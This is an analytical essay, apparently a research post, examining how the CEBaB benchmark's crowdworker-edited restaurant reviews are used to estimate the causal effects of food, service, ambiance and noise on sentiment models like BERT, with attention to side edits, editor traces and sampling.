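| 5 stars | 0.20 | 0.02 | −0.18 |

The last column is the estimated individual effect, a vector of five numbers that add up to zero because each column of probabilities adds up to one. Probability has moved from the top of the scale to the bottom, with hardly any change in the middle.

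Five numbers are awkward to report, so Abraham and colleagues convert them to a single difference in stars when they publish averages. They take the most probable rating for each text and subtract one from the other. In this example the most probable rating falls from four to two, so the effect is −2 stars. Another way is to average the ratings, weighted by their probabilities. That average is 3.73 for the excellent lobster and 2.15 for the terrible one, so the effect is −1.58 stars.

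Both conversions are valid, but the one based on the most probable rating can change abruptly when the probabilities shift slightly. If the model had given the review with the terrible lobster a probability of 0.33 for two stars and 0.34 for three, with the other numbers unchanged, the weighted effect would shrink only from −1.58 to −1.46, while the effect based on the most probable rating would shrink from −2 to −1.

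The measured human effect of an edit can depend on how the readers' ratings are combined. In one pair, the original diner complained of flavourless, rubbery pasta and a 45-minute wait, and five readers gave the review 1, 1, 1, 2 and 2 stars. A worker then edited the review to call the pasta amazing but kept the wait, and the ratings were 3, 3, 3, 3 and 1. The majority rating rose by two stars, while the average rose by only 1.2, from 1.4 to 2.6. The definition of the human effect refers to a text's overall label, which suggests the majority rating, so the effect recorded for a single pair can be much larger or smaller than the average change in ratings.

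### From single pairs to averages

Goyal and colleagues introduced the average concept effect for image classifiers and defined it mainly for concepts that are either present or absent, such as a car in a photograph. For concepts with more values, they compared two values at a time. They were more interested in explaining how a classifier treats a whole class of images than how it treats a single image, because an image's pixels fully determine the output, which leaves no room for confounding.

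Abraham and colleagues start from the single case instead. They think the most practical question is why a model gave a particular output for an actual text, and they build the average from the individual effects:

estimated CaCE = (1/n) × the sum of f(text with C = c′) − f(text with C = c) over all n pairs

This formula averages over the n pairs in the dataset, whereas Goyal and colleagues average over everything the data-generating process could produce. An original with more successful edits contributes more pairs, so it has more influence on the result. The human effect uses the same formula with h in place of f.

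Here are the results for readers and for BERT, in stars:

| Concept | Group | Negative to positive | Negative to not mentioned | Positive to not mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | Readers | 1.84 | 1.37 | −1.02 |
| Food | BERT | 1.90 | 1.00 | −0.82 |
| Service | Readers | 0.98 | 0.91 | −0.53 |
| Service | BERT | 1.42 | 0.89 | −0.45 |
| Ambiance | Readers | 0.93 | 0.91 | −0.50 |
| Ambiance | BERT | 1.27 | 0.79 | −0.50 |
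| Noise | Readers | 0.72 | 0.48 | −0.47 |
| Noise | BERT | 0.75 | 0.44 | −0.23 |

Food has the largest effect in every column, for both BERT and the readers. Hiding a complaint tends to change the rating more than hiding praise. For the readers, hiding a complaint about the service adds 0.91 stars, while hiding praise of it subtracts 0.53. The same holds for ambiance and food, though the readers' figures for noise are almost equal.

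How much more food matters than service depends on the scale. On the five-star scale, changing food from negative to positive raises readers' ratings not quite twice as much as the same change in service. Abraham and colleagues also computed the effects after dropping three-star ratings and grouping the rest as unfavourable (one or two stars) or favourable (four or five). On this scale, the effect is 0.77 for food, 0.25 for service, 0.14 for ambiance and 0.08 for noise, where 1 would mean that every verdict flipped from unfavourable to favourable. Food therefore matters about three times as much as service. Better service often seems to raise a rating somewhat without moving it from unfavourable to favourable.

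### Does BERT overreact to service?

BERT's service effect exceeds the readers' by 0.44 stars. This difference shows that BERT gives service too much weight only if both figures come from the same text pairs, and there are good reasons to doubt that they do.

The readers' figures come from statistics that combine the training, development and test portions. Abraham and colleagues do not say which portion BERT's figures come from, but they report their detailed scores for explanation methods on the test portion, so BERT's figures may come from there too. If so, BERT's figures would leave out every family with a disputed star rating, while the readers' figures would include many pairs from such families.

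The published numbers can also be checked against each other. If a review has three versions, with the service bad, not mentioned and good, the change in rating from bad to good must equal the change from bad to not mentioned plus the change from not mentioned to good. This is arithmetic, so it holds whether a reader or a model gives the ratings. Averages over the same reviews must add up in the same way, apart from rounding.

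| Concept | Readers, in one step | Readers, in two steps | BERT, in one step | BERT, in two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.84 | 2.39 | 1.90 | 1.82 |
| Service | 0.98 | 1.44 | 1.42 | 1.34 |
| Ambiance | 0.93 | 1.41 | 1.27 | 1.29 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

In the readers' figures for service, the steps from negative to not mentioned and from not mentioned to positive add up to 1.44 stars, but the direct step from negative to positive is 0.98. The three columns of readers' figures must therefore rest on different sets of reviews. This fits the pair counts for food, where 898 pairs compare negative with positive and 1,316 compare negative with not mentioned. The choice of pairs changes the readers' service effect by 0.46 stars, slightly more than the gap between the readers and BERT.

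BERT's figures add up to within 0.08 stars for every concept. If they came from the same uneven mix of pairs as the readers' figures, they would probably be off by similar amounts. The simpler explanation is that BERT's figures come from a different, better-balanced set of pairs, though BERT may instead respond to a concept much more evenly across reviews than people do.

The effects of hiding mentions of service also suggest that BERT probably isn't oversensitive to service. If BERT overreacted when bad service became good, it would have to overreact to at least one half of that change, either losing the complaint or gaining the praise. But hiding a complaint about service moves BERT's prediction by 0.89 stars and the readers' rating by 0.91, and hiding praise moves them by 0.45 and 0.53. Across all four concepts, BERT's shift is larger than the readers' in every change from negative to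 positive and in none of the changes to not mentioned.

Abraham and colleagues give small margins of error for BERT, such as 0.04 stars for the service figure. That margin describes how much the result varied when they trained the model five times, but it doesn't include the effect of choosing other pairs.

A fair comparison would take one set of pairs, compute the readers' effect and BERT's effect for each, and average the differences between them. It would also use the same kind of rating for both, since a majority of five readers and the most probable of five classes are not obviously equivalent. The researchers have released the texts, the ratings and the trained models, so nobody would need to hire new crowdworkers for this. (Version 1.1 of the data is the one to use, because version 1.0 gave some texts the same identifier.)

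The close match for food needs the same check as the gap for service. In the two-step figures, food changes readers' ratings by 2.39 stars and BERT's by 1.82. By that measure, BERT underreacts to food by more than half a star, even though it seemed to respond almost exactly as people do.

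## Does an edit keep the situation fixed and change only one thing?

A pair of reviews and two runs of a model give a difference in stars. To call that difference the effect of the food, one needs an argument with at least five premises:

1. The editor preserves the situation, so everything behind the original review, apart from the concepts under study, also lies behind the edited one.
2. The editor changes the target concept and makes no side edits, which are changes that the target concept did not call for.
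3. If the target concept would have affected other concepts, the pair handles those consequences in a stated way.
4. The one text that the editor wrote can stand for all the texts that the changed situation might have produced.
5. The pairs resemble the reviews that the conclusion is about.

If premises 1 to 4 hold, the difference between the two outputs is the effect of the concept for that diner on that evening. Premise 5 matters only for averages. A developer studying only how the model reacts to wording mainly needs premise 2.

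Premises 1 to 3 depend on what editors do to a text, and CEBaB's published examples give some evidence about that.

### Premise 1: the editor was not at the dinner

Abraham and colleagues describe the workers' task in two ways. In one caption, the workers write the reviews "that would have been written if some aspect of the dining experience were changed", so the rest of the evening stays fixed. In the section on data collection, they hold all other properties of the original text constant. The two tasks would be the same if a review recorded everything about the evening, but most reviews leave out nearly all of it.

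One original reads "The food was average, but the service was terrible." We can't tell from this what the diner ordered, what it cost, how much they had looked forward to it, or whether "average" sums up one awful dish and three good ones. A worker changed "average" to "above average", and the majority rating rose from two stars to three. After a better meal, the diner might have written exactly that, or they might have named the dish they liked or been too content to call the service terrible. If annoyance made them write the review, they might not have written one at all, whereas an editor always produces a text.

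Keeping the wording can even make it harder to keep the situation fixed. In the pair about rubbery pasta and a 45-minute wait, the original ends with "Very poor, indeed." The worker changed the pasta to great but kept that ending. The diner had presumably meant the whole meal, and someone who loved the pasta would probably not have ended the review that way. *Unsupervised Editing for Counterfactual Stories* (2021) describes a program that rewrites a story's ending to fit a changed condition. It first looks for passages in the old ending that contradict the new condition, then proposes edits and accepts or rejects them based on fluency and coherence. A crowdworker can get the food label right without checking for such contradictions.

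The best reply is that an edit preserves features of the text without anyone having to measure them. In the causal diagram that Gat and colleagues draw for CEBaB, an unobserved background variable may stand for the writer's style and the review's syntax and length. These carry over in the sentences the editor leaves alone. Another diner's review with the same concept labels as the edited one would share these features only by chance.

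Premise 1 is also stricter than the effect requires. It is enough for the model to score the edited review about the same as the review the diner would have written, even if the wording differs. For example, a wrong guess about the price does no harm if the model ignores prices. This weaker requirement is easier to meet, but a pair that meets it for one model can be misleading for another.

Toker and colleagues tried one possible check on their own pairs, which a language model had written, by asking annotators how likely it was that the same person had written both texts, in a parallel world where the concept was different. The average answer across 312 judgments was 4.44 out of 5. Readers of CEBaB could answer the same question, but a high score would show only that the pairs are plausible. The readers don't know the situation either, and two texts that share most of their words will look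 like one person's work anyway.

A stricter check would need new data. When diners write their reviews, they could also answer questions about the bill, their company and their expectations. Workers would then edit what the reviews say about the food. One group of readers would answer the same questions from the originals, and another from the edits. If the edits made readers guess a different bill or different company, the workers had changed the situation. Even this check would cover only the parts of the situation that readers can infer from a review.

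### Premise 2: changes that no label records

Two texts count as an edit pair if only one of CEBaB's four labels differs, which leaves the price, the wait, the spelling and the strength of the diner's feelings free to change. Something unlabelled does change in at least three of the eight randomly chosen pairs that Abraham and colleagues print. The table shows those three below a pair that looks clean:

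| The two versions | Labelled change | Readers' stars | Average change in CEBaB | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food "average" / "above average" | food: negative to positive | 2 to 3 | +1.84 | 0.11 |
| "We hated" / "We loved our afternoon at Shorebreak!" | ambiance: negative to not mentioned | 1 to 5 | +0.91 | 0.08 |
| "a HOTEL restaurant" / "an extremely loud restaurant" | noise: not mentioned to negative | 3 to 1 | −0.48 | 0.26 |
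| Food "disgusting and very unreasonable!!!!!" / no remark on food | food: negative to not mentioned | 2 to 5 | +1.37 | 0.61 |

The last column applies CEBaB's measure, character changes divided by the length of the longer text, to the printed versions.

"We hated our afternoon at Shorebreak!" and "We loved our afternoon at Shorebreak!" are both edits of an original that the sample doesn't include. The first was meant to make the ambiance negative, and the second to hide the diner's opinion of it. But the workers wrote opposite verdicts on the whole afternoon. The dataset nevertheless treats the pair as a change from bad ambiance to no mention of ambiance, with a four-star difference in rating.

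Even the ambiance labels barely differ. Three of five labellers thought the text with "hated" expressed a negative view of the ambiance, and three of five couldn't tell what view the text with "loved" expressed. If one of the three who labelled the "hated" text negative had voted differently, the two texts would not have been an edit pair.

The edit of the original hotel sentence adds a complaint about noise, but it also drops the hotel and whatever the diner meant to convey with the capital letters. The sentence still opens with "At the heart of it", so noise becomes the essential fact about the restaurant. In the last pair, "very unreasonable" probably refers to the price, for which CEBaB has no label. The edit removes that remark along with the complaint about the food, so price may explain part of the three-star rise.

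Eight pairs are too few to estimate how common side edits are, and deciding what counts as one takes judgment. Still, if only one pair in twenty had a side edit as obvious as these, a random sample of eight would contain three or more such pairs less than 1% of the time.

Side edits would do little harm to an average if they cancelled out. In their proofs, Gat and colleagues assume that a model's score for an approximate counterfactual equals its score for the true one plus an error that averages zero. In the three pairs above, though, the side edits seem to exaggerate the effect. One pair reverses the whole verdict when only the ambiance should change, and another loses a second complaint along with the first. If 5% of the 585 pairs that go from negative ambiance to no mention were like the Shorebreak pair, the readers' average for the rest would be 0.75 stars instead of 0.91. (Some errors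 go the other way. "Very poor, indeed" presumably kept the rating of the improved pasta down.)

*VoirDire* (2026) treats the same problem mathematically for language models that judge other models' answers. It uses rewrites that should change only an irrelevant attribute of an answer, but it allows for rewrites that mistakenly alter the content the judge is supposed to assess, or other attributes. It derives a bound on the resulting error that grows with the frequency and size of each kind of mistake.

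There is a good reply to the objection about side edits, which is that they are in plain view. An analyst who compares ordinary reviews may never find out what else differed between two evenings, but every difference between two texts is on the page. Anyone who suspects that the missing hotel matters can write "an extremely loud HOTEL restaurant" and run the model again. For a single pair this nearly settles the matter. For 9,768 pairs it takes a procedure, and several are available:

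- Gat and colleagues trained classifiers to recognize the concepts and discarded machine-written edits in which a concept that should have stayed fixed had changed. This catches side edits to labelled concepts only.
- CEBaB includes the individual votes behind each label, so a researcher could keep only the pairs in which at least four of five labellers agreed about the target concept in both texts. That would remove the Shorebreak pair but not the hotel, since the labellers agreed about the noise.
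- A program can count exclamation marks, misspellings and words, and show whether they change systematically with the target concept. In the jazz brunch pair, for instance, the ambiance is "quiet" in the version with great service and "quite" in the other.

*RATE* (2024) describes another check, which doesn't require listing in advance what else an edit might have changed. It uses rewrites by a language model to estimate how an attribute such as sentiment affects a reward model, which scores answers. One rewrite changes the attribute, and a second changes it back. If the rewrites changed nothing else, the scores should return to their original distribution. They did not, so the rewrites also changed other things.

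CEBaB's workers could do the same. A worker who had never seen the original would receive "an extremely loud restaurant" and instructions to hide the opinion about noise. They wouldn't know about the hotel, so the model's score for the result would probably differ from its score for the original. But the test doesn't detect side edits that are reversible. If workers add exclamation marks whenever they write a complaint and delete them whenever they write praise, the round trip restores the original text, even though every pair contains the side edit. A change between "hated" and "loved" could go undetected in the same way.

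### Is a small edit a clean edit?

Toker and colleagues note that researchers often judge the quality of a counterfactual text by how much of the original wording it keeps, although the definition of a counterfactual doesn't require this overlap.

The pairs in the table suggest that edit distance is a poor guide to whether an edit changes only one thing. The Shorebreak sentences differ in only three of 37 characters, making them the closest of the four pairs, but they have the worst side edit. The hotel edit has a distance of 0.26, near CEBaB's lower peak of 0.28, so it changed about as much of the text as a typical small edit.

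Even a faithful edit can produce a large distance. A diner who wrote four sentences about an excellent lobster would probably have written several about a terrible one, so a faithful edit has to replace all four. The peak near 0.77 may therefore come partly from reviews that were mostly about the target concept, as well as from short reviews and deleted opinions.

An editor who changes only three words has few chances to make unintended changes, and anyone can check the result in seconds. This helps a developer trace a change in score to particular words. But an editor who tries to change as little as possible may also leave out changes that belong to the concept, such as the extra detail an angry diner would give about a bad meal. If the model responds to the amount of complaint as well as its presence, small edits will understate the effect.

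To test whether asking for small edits distorts the results, researchers could have workers edit the same reviews under two instructions, one asking for the fewest possible changes and the other for what the diner would have written if one thing had been different. If both sets of edits gave the same effects, asking for small edits would have done no harm. If they differed, the researchers would still have to work out which set was closer to what diners write.

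### Premise 3: what else the change would have caused

Suppose a diner loves the lobster and describes a slow waiter as pleasantly unhurried. If the lobster had been terrible, the diner would have called the waiter negligent. The waiter behaves the same way in both cases, but the food changes the diner's view of the service.

The model from the first section's example, which adds one star for good food and two for good service, gives the original review five stars. There are two ways to work out the effect of the terrible lobster:

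direct effect = f(bad food, good service) − f(good food, good service) = 4 − 5 = −1

total effect = f(bad food, bad service) − f(good food, good service) = 2 − 5 = −3

A concept's direct effect is its effect when all other concepts are held fixed. Its total effect also includes the effects of any changes it causes in other concepts (here, the two stars lost because the diner turned against the waiter). If only three in ten such diners turned against the waiter, the average total effect would be −1 − 0.3 × 2 = −1.6 stars, while the direct effect would still be −1.

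A CEBaB worker who has to make the food negative and keep everything else constant will leave the comment about the unhurried waiter alone, so the pair measures the direct effect. The rule for edit pairs has the same result. If a worker instead wrote what the diner would have written after a bad meal, with a harsher comment about the waiter as well, two labels would change and the texts would not count as an edit pair.

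The definition of the individual concept effect, however, changes the food and fixes the situation, but allows any effects of that change, including on the diner's opinion of the service. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) has a similar gap between definition and procedure. Its ideal counterfactual changes one attribute of an answer, lets other features change as a result, and keeps the background fixed. The paper calls such texts intractable to produce and instead asks a language model for rewrites with minimal changes to other attributes. These rewrites come closer to measuring a direct effect.

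CEBaB's causal graph assumes that no concept affects another. If that holds for diners, the direct and total effects are equal. But I doubt that a ruined dinner leaves their opinion of the waiter unchanged.

A more convincing answer is that the direct effect is worth knowing, as long as it is labeled as the direct effect. A developer who wants to know how much a model relies on remarks about food needs the direct effect, because a total effect would also include the model's response to remarks about service. A restaurant chain considering hiring a better cook needs the total effect. CEBaB's averages for BERT are 1.90 stars for food and 1.42 for service. If better food turned a complaint about service into praise in one review out of five, and the effects simply add up, the total effect of food would be 1.90 + 0.2 × 1.42 = 2.18 stars, compared with a direct effect of 1.90.

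The "one in five" figure would have to come from diners, because the edit pairs hold the service label fixed by design. The owner who tosses a coin to decide which tables get the good lobster could count how many reviews from each group complain about the service. If the tables with bad lobster complained more, food would affect opinions of service, and the direct effect would be the wrong number for the chain.

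Researchers could also ask editors to aim for the total effect. Gat and colleagues explain how to do this with a language model, by prompting it to keep confounding concepts fixed while letting the mediators vary. Mediators are concepts that the target concept affects and that in turn affect the text. For a direct effect, the model is prompted to keep the mediators fixed as well.

Toker and colleagues compared such prompts on job applicants' personal statements, using total effects from their own causal model as the reference. The average error was 0.54 when the prompt fixed every other concept and 0.57 when it named the mediators and left them free. The prompt that fixed everything also ranked effects by size more accurately, scoring 0.58 against 0.54 (higher is better). The prompt with free mediators is described as the best in the paper's text, but it scored worse in the results table.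 The differences are small and come from a single dataset. Still, allowing a writer to change whatever the edit would affect seems to help little when the writer has to guess what that is, and a human editor would face the same problem.

### Taking a mention away

In 61% of CEBaB's edit pairs, one text is labeled "not mentioned", so most of the dataset's effects come from adding or removing an opinion rather than reversing one.

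The labels combine what the diner thought of the food with whether the diner wrote about it, and these can vary separately. Changing "negative" to "positive" alters the opinion and keeps the mention, but changing it to "not mentioned" removes the mention and leaves the opinion unclear. The workers were instructed to hide the opinion, which suggests a diner who still found the lobster terrible and chose not to say so. Such a diner might have written a negative review of everything else. But the edited text could equally come from a diner who thought the lobster was fine and had nothing to say about it.

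Survey researchers face a similar choice when they study how information changes behaviour. *Identifying Causal Effects in Information Provision Experiments* (2023) distinguishes experiments in which every group receives a signal, but not the same one, from experiments in which one group receives no signal. Turning praise into a complaint resembles the first design, because the reader learns something about the food either way. Deleting the complaint resembles the second, because the reader has to assume what the food is like. The measured effect then depends partly on that assumption, and a model's assumption may differ from a person's.

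Removing a remark can also make the others more prominent. *Generalization Issues in Conjoint Experiment* (2024) discusses survey experiments in which the control group never hears about an attribute, such as a politician's corruption, and points out that this affects respondents' attention. Removing the lobster from the toy review leaves only "Excellent decor, but rude waiter". The remark about the waiter now makes up half of the text, so a model may give it more weight.

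Toker and colleagues tested a method that erases a concept from a model's internal representation. They used it only on medical posts, where the concept can really be absent because a patient may not have the symptom. They considered erasure ill-defined for concepts such as gender, where any change replaces one actual value with another. Restaurant food is more like gender in this respect, because a dinner included food even if the review doesn't mention it.

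The pairs with a removed mention are still useful. They show what the model would have done if the diner had not mentioned the food, which a review site that lets people tick boxes for topics might want to know. They are also necessary for testing explanation methods such as CausaLM, which can estimate the effect of removing a concept but not of reversing it.

Diners' food ratings on OpenTable could help show what it usually means when a review doesn't mention the food. If diners who don't mention it mostly gave it middling ratings, "not mentioned" would be a fair stand-in for unremarkable food. If their ratings varied as much as everyone else's, we could infer little about the meal from the label, and its effects would concern only what people choose to write about.

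## Can one edited text stand for all the texts that might have been written?

If the lobster had been terrible, the diner might have written only "Terrible lobster", described sending the plate back, or joked about the decor. A sentiment model may score these versions differently. The individual concept effect is defined as an average over all of them, but researchers compute it from the one version that a crowdworker wrote. Premise 4 of the argument is that this one version is enough.

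### Premise 4: two edits of the same review

Suppose the model gives the original review four stars, and would give one, two, two and three stars to four equally likely reviews that call the lobster terrible. Those four average two stars, so the effect is −2. If the worker happens to write the review that gets three stars, the measured effect is only −1. Wording noise is the difference between the score of the text someone wrote and the average score of the texts they might have written.

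The original review's wording is also partly luck. Suppose the diner called the decor "to die for", and the model took off half a star because it wrongly treated "die" as negative. Most other wordings of the same evening would avoid this penalty. The definition compares the actual review's score with an average over wordings, so it would show a rise of about half a star even if the food were good in both cases. An edit that leaves the decor alone keeps the phrase in both versions, so the penalty cancels out. The edit is arguably better than the definition for isolating the food's effect on one review. Such accidents should average out over many diners.

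CEBaB offers some direct evidence about wording noise, because it includes 176 pairs of edits made to the same review with the same goal. Both edits have a majority star rating in 132 of these pairs, and Abraham and colleagues report that in most of those, the two ratings differ by at most one star. They also find that most pairs differ only slightly in average rating, and conclude that editing adds some noise but that this noise has little effect on the final rating.

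That seems fair for large effects. Changing the food from negative to positive raises readers' ratings by 1.84 stars on average, so the direction is still clear despite a one-star discrepancy. But changing the noise from negative to positive raises ratings by only 0.72 stars, which a one-star discrepancy could hide. Some of the discrepancy comes from the readers, since one changed vote can change the majority rating among five readers.

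A model's scores don't have that problem. Anyone could run a model on both texts in all 176 cases and measure how much its scores differ. If the noise in the two edits is independent and equal in size, dividing the typical difference by √2 gives the noise in one edit.

Close agreement between the two edits would not show that either resembles what the diner would have written. Both workers started from the same sentences and neither was at the dinner, so they could both depart from the diner's likely wording in the same way.

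### More pairs reduce the noise but not the trace

A simplified model separates the two problems:

measured difference = true effect + wording noise + editor's trace

The editor's trace is the shift in the model's score that recurs across pairs because a crowdworker, not the diner, wrote the new words. A side edit, by contrast, may occur in only one pair. The formula assumes that the three parts simply add up, that the noise averages zero and that every edit has the same trace, though none of these assumptions is exactly true.

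Suppose the noise in one pair is typically 0.8 stars and the trace is −0.2 stars. Both figures are invented. CEBaB's smallest group has 208 pairs and its largest has 1,316.

| Number of pairs averaged | Typical noise in the average | Trace in the average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | −0.20 |
| 16 | 0.20 | −0.20 |
| 208 | 0.06 | −0.20 |
| 1,316 | 0.02 | −0.20 |

The noise in the average shrinks with the square root of the number of pairs, but the trace stays the same. If the true effect is −1 star and the trace adds −0.2, the average settles at −1.2. Collecting more pairs narrows the margin of error around −1.2 without bringing the average closer to −1.

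Even the noise may shrink more slowly than the table suggests, because pairs that share an editor are not fully independent. CEBaB's 183 editors averaged about 70 edits each, and the 15 most productive wrote about 3,700, or 29% of the total. If each editor has personal habits, the error from those habits depends on the number of editors and how evenly they share the work, so a thousand more edits by the same few people would barely reduce it.

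### Workers who write alike may not write like diners

Abraham and colleagues used RoBERTa to identify a text's writer from among five workers, and it did somewhat better than random guessing. With ten candidates, it was right 14% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing, and with fifteen it was right 11% of the time, compared with 7%. But on a measure that gives every worker equal weight, it did worse than random guessing, scoring 0.05 against 0.10 with ten candidates and 0.04 against 0.07 with fifteen. This may be because it predicted a few productive workers too often.

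Other datasets show much stronger signs of who wrote each text. In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) trained BERT on a similar task. On CommonsenseQA, a set of questions about everyday knowledge, it recognized each of the five most productive writers with scores between 0.76 and 0.91, where 1 is perfect. On MNLI, a much larger dataset of sentence pairs, the scores were below 0.5. CommonsenseQA workers wrote whole questions, whereas a CEBaB worker may change only three words in a diner's review, which leaves less of the worker's writing to recognize. The CEBaB test with five candidates also had only 1,105 training texts.

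Given the result of CEBaB's test, its most productive workers probably did not have strong personal writing habits, but the test cannot detect habits that all the workers share. If every worker wrote in the same stilted way, the classifier could not tell them apart, and its score would be close to chance.

To find a trace that edited texts share, researchers would have to compare edits with originals. BERT could usually tell the two apart in Kaushik and colleagues' film reviews. *Detecting Local Insights from Global Labels* (2019) also tries to identify the individual words that reveal an editor. It discusses whether the difference between revised and ordinary reviews matters, and notes that unusual phrases can be useful in a test. They are useful to a developer who wants to know how a model handles them, but for a restaurant chain that wants to predict its scores, the difference matters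 if it changes the model's output. It may not change the output, since a classifier may detect an editor from spelling that the sentiment model ignores.

CEBaB gives good reason to suspect a shared trace, because the diners wrote in 2010 about meals they had eaten, while the workers wrote in 2022 about meals they had only read about. A diner might complain that the scallops were raw in the middle. A worker who doesn't know what anyone ordered may just write "the food was terrible". If general verdicts affect a model's output more than specific complaints do, the edits will exaggerate the effect of bad food.

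BERT may also have adapted to such edits during training. CEBaB's smaller training set contains one text from each family, and the training families average 6.7 texts, one original and the rest edits. If every text in a family was equally likely to be selected, about 85% of the training texts were edits. A model trained on ordinary reviews might respond differently to the workers' style.

Some workers may also have written texts for both training and testing. Geva and colleagues recommend using different writers for each. When they did this with small groups of writers in OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, accuracy fell in all five trials, by up to 23 percentage points. Results for the other two datasets were mixed.

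### Comparing two edits cancels a constant trace

Suppose a review has an original with good food and an edit with bad food. Apart from wording noise, the comparison gives:

(score with bad food + trace) − score with good food = effect + trace

If a worker wrote both versions, the trace appears twice and cancels:

(score with bad food + trace) − (score with good food + trace) = effect

But when both texts are edits, both contain wording noise, so the typical noise in a pair rises from 0.8 to about 1.13 stars. With the invented figures above, comparing two edits still gives the smaller expected squared error once there are more than 16 pairs.

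CEBaB has many pairs of edits, but not always for the reviews where they would help most. Workers changed a concept only to values that the original did not have, so a review that praises the lobster has an edit with a complaint and an edit with no mention of food, but no edit with praise. With rare exceptions, two edits can contrast praise with complaint only if the original did not mention the concept. Comparing a complaint with a deletion is less likely to cancel the trace, because a worker who deletes a sentence may add no words of their own.

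Analysts can also balance the direction of the edits. When measuring the effect of changing the opinion of the food from negative to positive, the trace of editing is added to the measured effect if the original was negative and subtracted if it was positive. If 70% of the pairs come from negative originals and 30% from positive ones, 40% of the trace remains (0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4). Giving the two groups equal weight removes the trace if it is the same in both directions. The resulting average counts both groups of diners equally, however common each is.

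### Editing a text twice

The double rewrites in *RATE* can reveal unintended changes, and they can also cancel traces left by rewriting. The method rewrites a text to change an attribute, then rewrites the result to change the attribute back. It compares the scores of these two rewrites and leaves out the score of the original, even when the original already expresses the attribute, so that both texts in the comparison have been rewritten.

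To test this, the researchers added typos to film reviews that began with a vowel. The true effect of the first letter on a reward model's score should be close to zero. But GPT-4o, which rewrote the reviews, also corrected typos without being asked. One review with typos scored −7.6. It scored −5.6 after a rewrite that removed the initial vowel, and still −5.6 after a second rewrite that restored it. Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by two points, while comparing the two rewrites gives the correct answer of zero. As the researchers added more typos, the error from using one rewrite grew, while the estimate from two rewrites stayed near zero.

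The advantage was smaller in two other tests. One measured how length affected a sentiment classifier, using about 9,000 film reviews in which the correlation between length and positive sentiment ranged from none to complete. Both methods gave effects near zero, but the single-rewrite estimate drifted downwards as the correlation increased. The other test used 5,148 answers to measure how much helpfulness raised a reward model's score, which should be the same amount however the sample is composed. Both methods gave nearly constant estimates, though the two-rewrite estimate was steadier. Rewriting twice therefore helped most in the test that the researchers had designed around a known habit of the rewriter.

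Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost about $60. A second round of human edits for all of CEBaB would cost about $3,200 at the original rate, not counting fees or new labels.

The proof that the method works assumes that the unintended changes follow the same pattern in both directions and that their effect on the score does not depend on the attribute. The paper presents these as sufficient conditions, to show that the approach can work. People could easily violate the first assumption, for example by adding exclamation marks to complaints but not to praise. The second would fail if a model penalized typos more in a negative review.

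Human edits could also fail because traces accumulate. GPT-4o can correct a typo only once, so its first and second rewrites are equally clean. But if each worker adds a stiff phrase and leaves the previous worker's phrase alone, the first edit has one such phrase and the second has two. Comparing the two edits then leaves a difference of one phrase, the same as comparing the first edit with the original. If two workers edited the original separately, each would add one phrase, and the traces would cancel when their edits were compared. Researchers could therefore ask one worker to rewrite the diner's praise as a complaint about the lobster and another to reword it without changing the opinion. The difference between the model's scores for the diner's praise and the reworded praise would also measure the trace directly.

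### Thousands of edits, but how many kinds?

People can express a low opinion of food in many ways, and the workers who write the edits may use only some of them. Suppose a model takes off 1.5 stars for a harsh adjective but only 0.5 for a story about sending a dish back. If 60% of diners' complaints use adjectives and 40% tell stories, the average effect is −1.1 stars. If 90% of the workers' complaints use adjectives and the rest tell stories, the edits give an average of −1.4. This difference is another form of editor's trace, and more edits by the same workers would not remove it.

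Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, examined how varied the edits were in two datasets. In one, the inference data from Kaushik and colleagues, workers edited sentences to change whether one follows from another. Joshi and He sorted these examples into six types according to the words that had changed. Three types made up 84% of the examples: replacing a short phrase (40%), replacing a few individual words (23%) and inserting words (21%). Only 3% added or removed a negation.

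Joshi and He trained RoBERTa on one type of edit at a time. After training on insertions, it was right on 79.3% of other insertions but only 67.8% of word replacements. A model trained on the same number of ordinary examples got 75.2% of the replacements right. When they included more types of edit while keeping the number of examples fixed, accuracy on a different inference dataset improved. Adding more edited examples helped less, and above about 2,000 examples, training on ordinary ones worked better. They suspect that the variety of edits did not grow as fast as the number of examples.

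Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, similarly found that adding edited examples helped, but no more than adding a similar number of ordinary ones. The improvement coincided with a greater variety of short word sequences.

These studies tested how well models learn from edits, not how accurately edits measure a concept's effect. The six types also describe changes in wording, and a worker can express many different opinions by replacing a phrase. The studies show that a large set of edits can still cover a task poorly. This is a reason to check CEBaB, but not evidence that its effect estimates are wrong.

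CEBaB's repeated edits may be similar because its reviews are mostly short, which gives workers few places to make a change. When two workers edited the same film review for Kaushik and colleagues, the places they changed overlapped by 41.6% in reviews of up to 50 tokens (words or punctuation marks), but by only 16.2% in the longest reviews. The similarity in CEBaB therefore does not settle whether one edited text can stand for all the others that might have been written.

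CEBaB already contains the data for a better check, because many of the diners' original reviews complain about food. Researchers could sort diners' and workers' complaints into verdicts, stories, sarcasm and so on, then compare how common each kind is. If the shares differ, researchers could compute the effect for each kind and weight the results by how often diners use it. The weighting would not work for a kind of complaint that the workers never wrote.

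### Premise 5: whose reviews the pairs describe

Even perfect edits give the wrong average if the reviews they start from are unrepresentative. Some of CEBaB's selection happened after the editing, because a single text without a majority star rating excluded its whole family from the development and test sets. If such texts were distributed randomly across families, this rule would exclude about 33% of families with three texts and 70% of families with nine. Families in the development and test sets are indeed slightly smaller, averaging 6.2 texts compared with 6.7 in training.

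The rule isn't needed to measure how much a model's own score changes, because that measurement requires concept labels but not star ratings. Researchers testing a model that has never seen CEBaB can use all 2,299 families.

The number of pairs also varies widely by concept. In the smallest group, one text complains about noise and the other doesn't mention it. The largest group has the same contrast for food. If individual pairs have the same amount of random error in both groups, the average for the smaller group has about 2.5 times as much random error. Food accounts for 36% of all pairs and noise for 17%, so an average over all pairs depends more on food than on any other concept.

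The answer can also depend on which texts originally had the attribute. RATE estimates the effect of making helpful answers unhelpful separately from the effect of making unhelpful answers helpful, and the two estimates sometimes differ substantially. The two directions could also differ for restaurant reviews, if only because a five-star review cannot gain a star. A chain that wants to know how a better cook would affect its ratings should look at edits that turn complaints about the food into praise.

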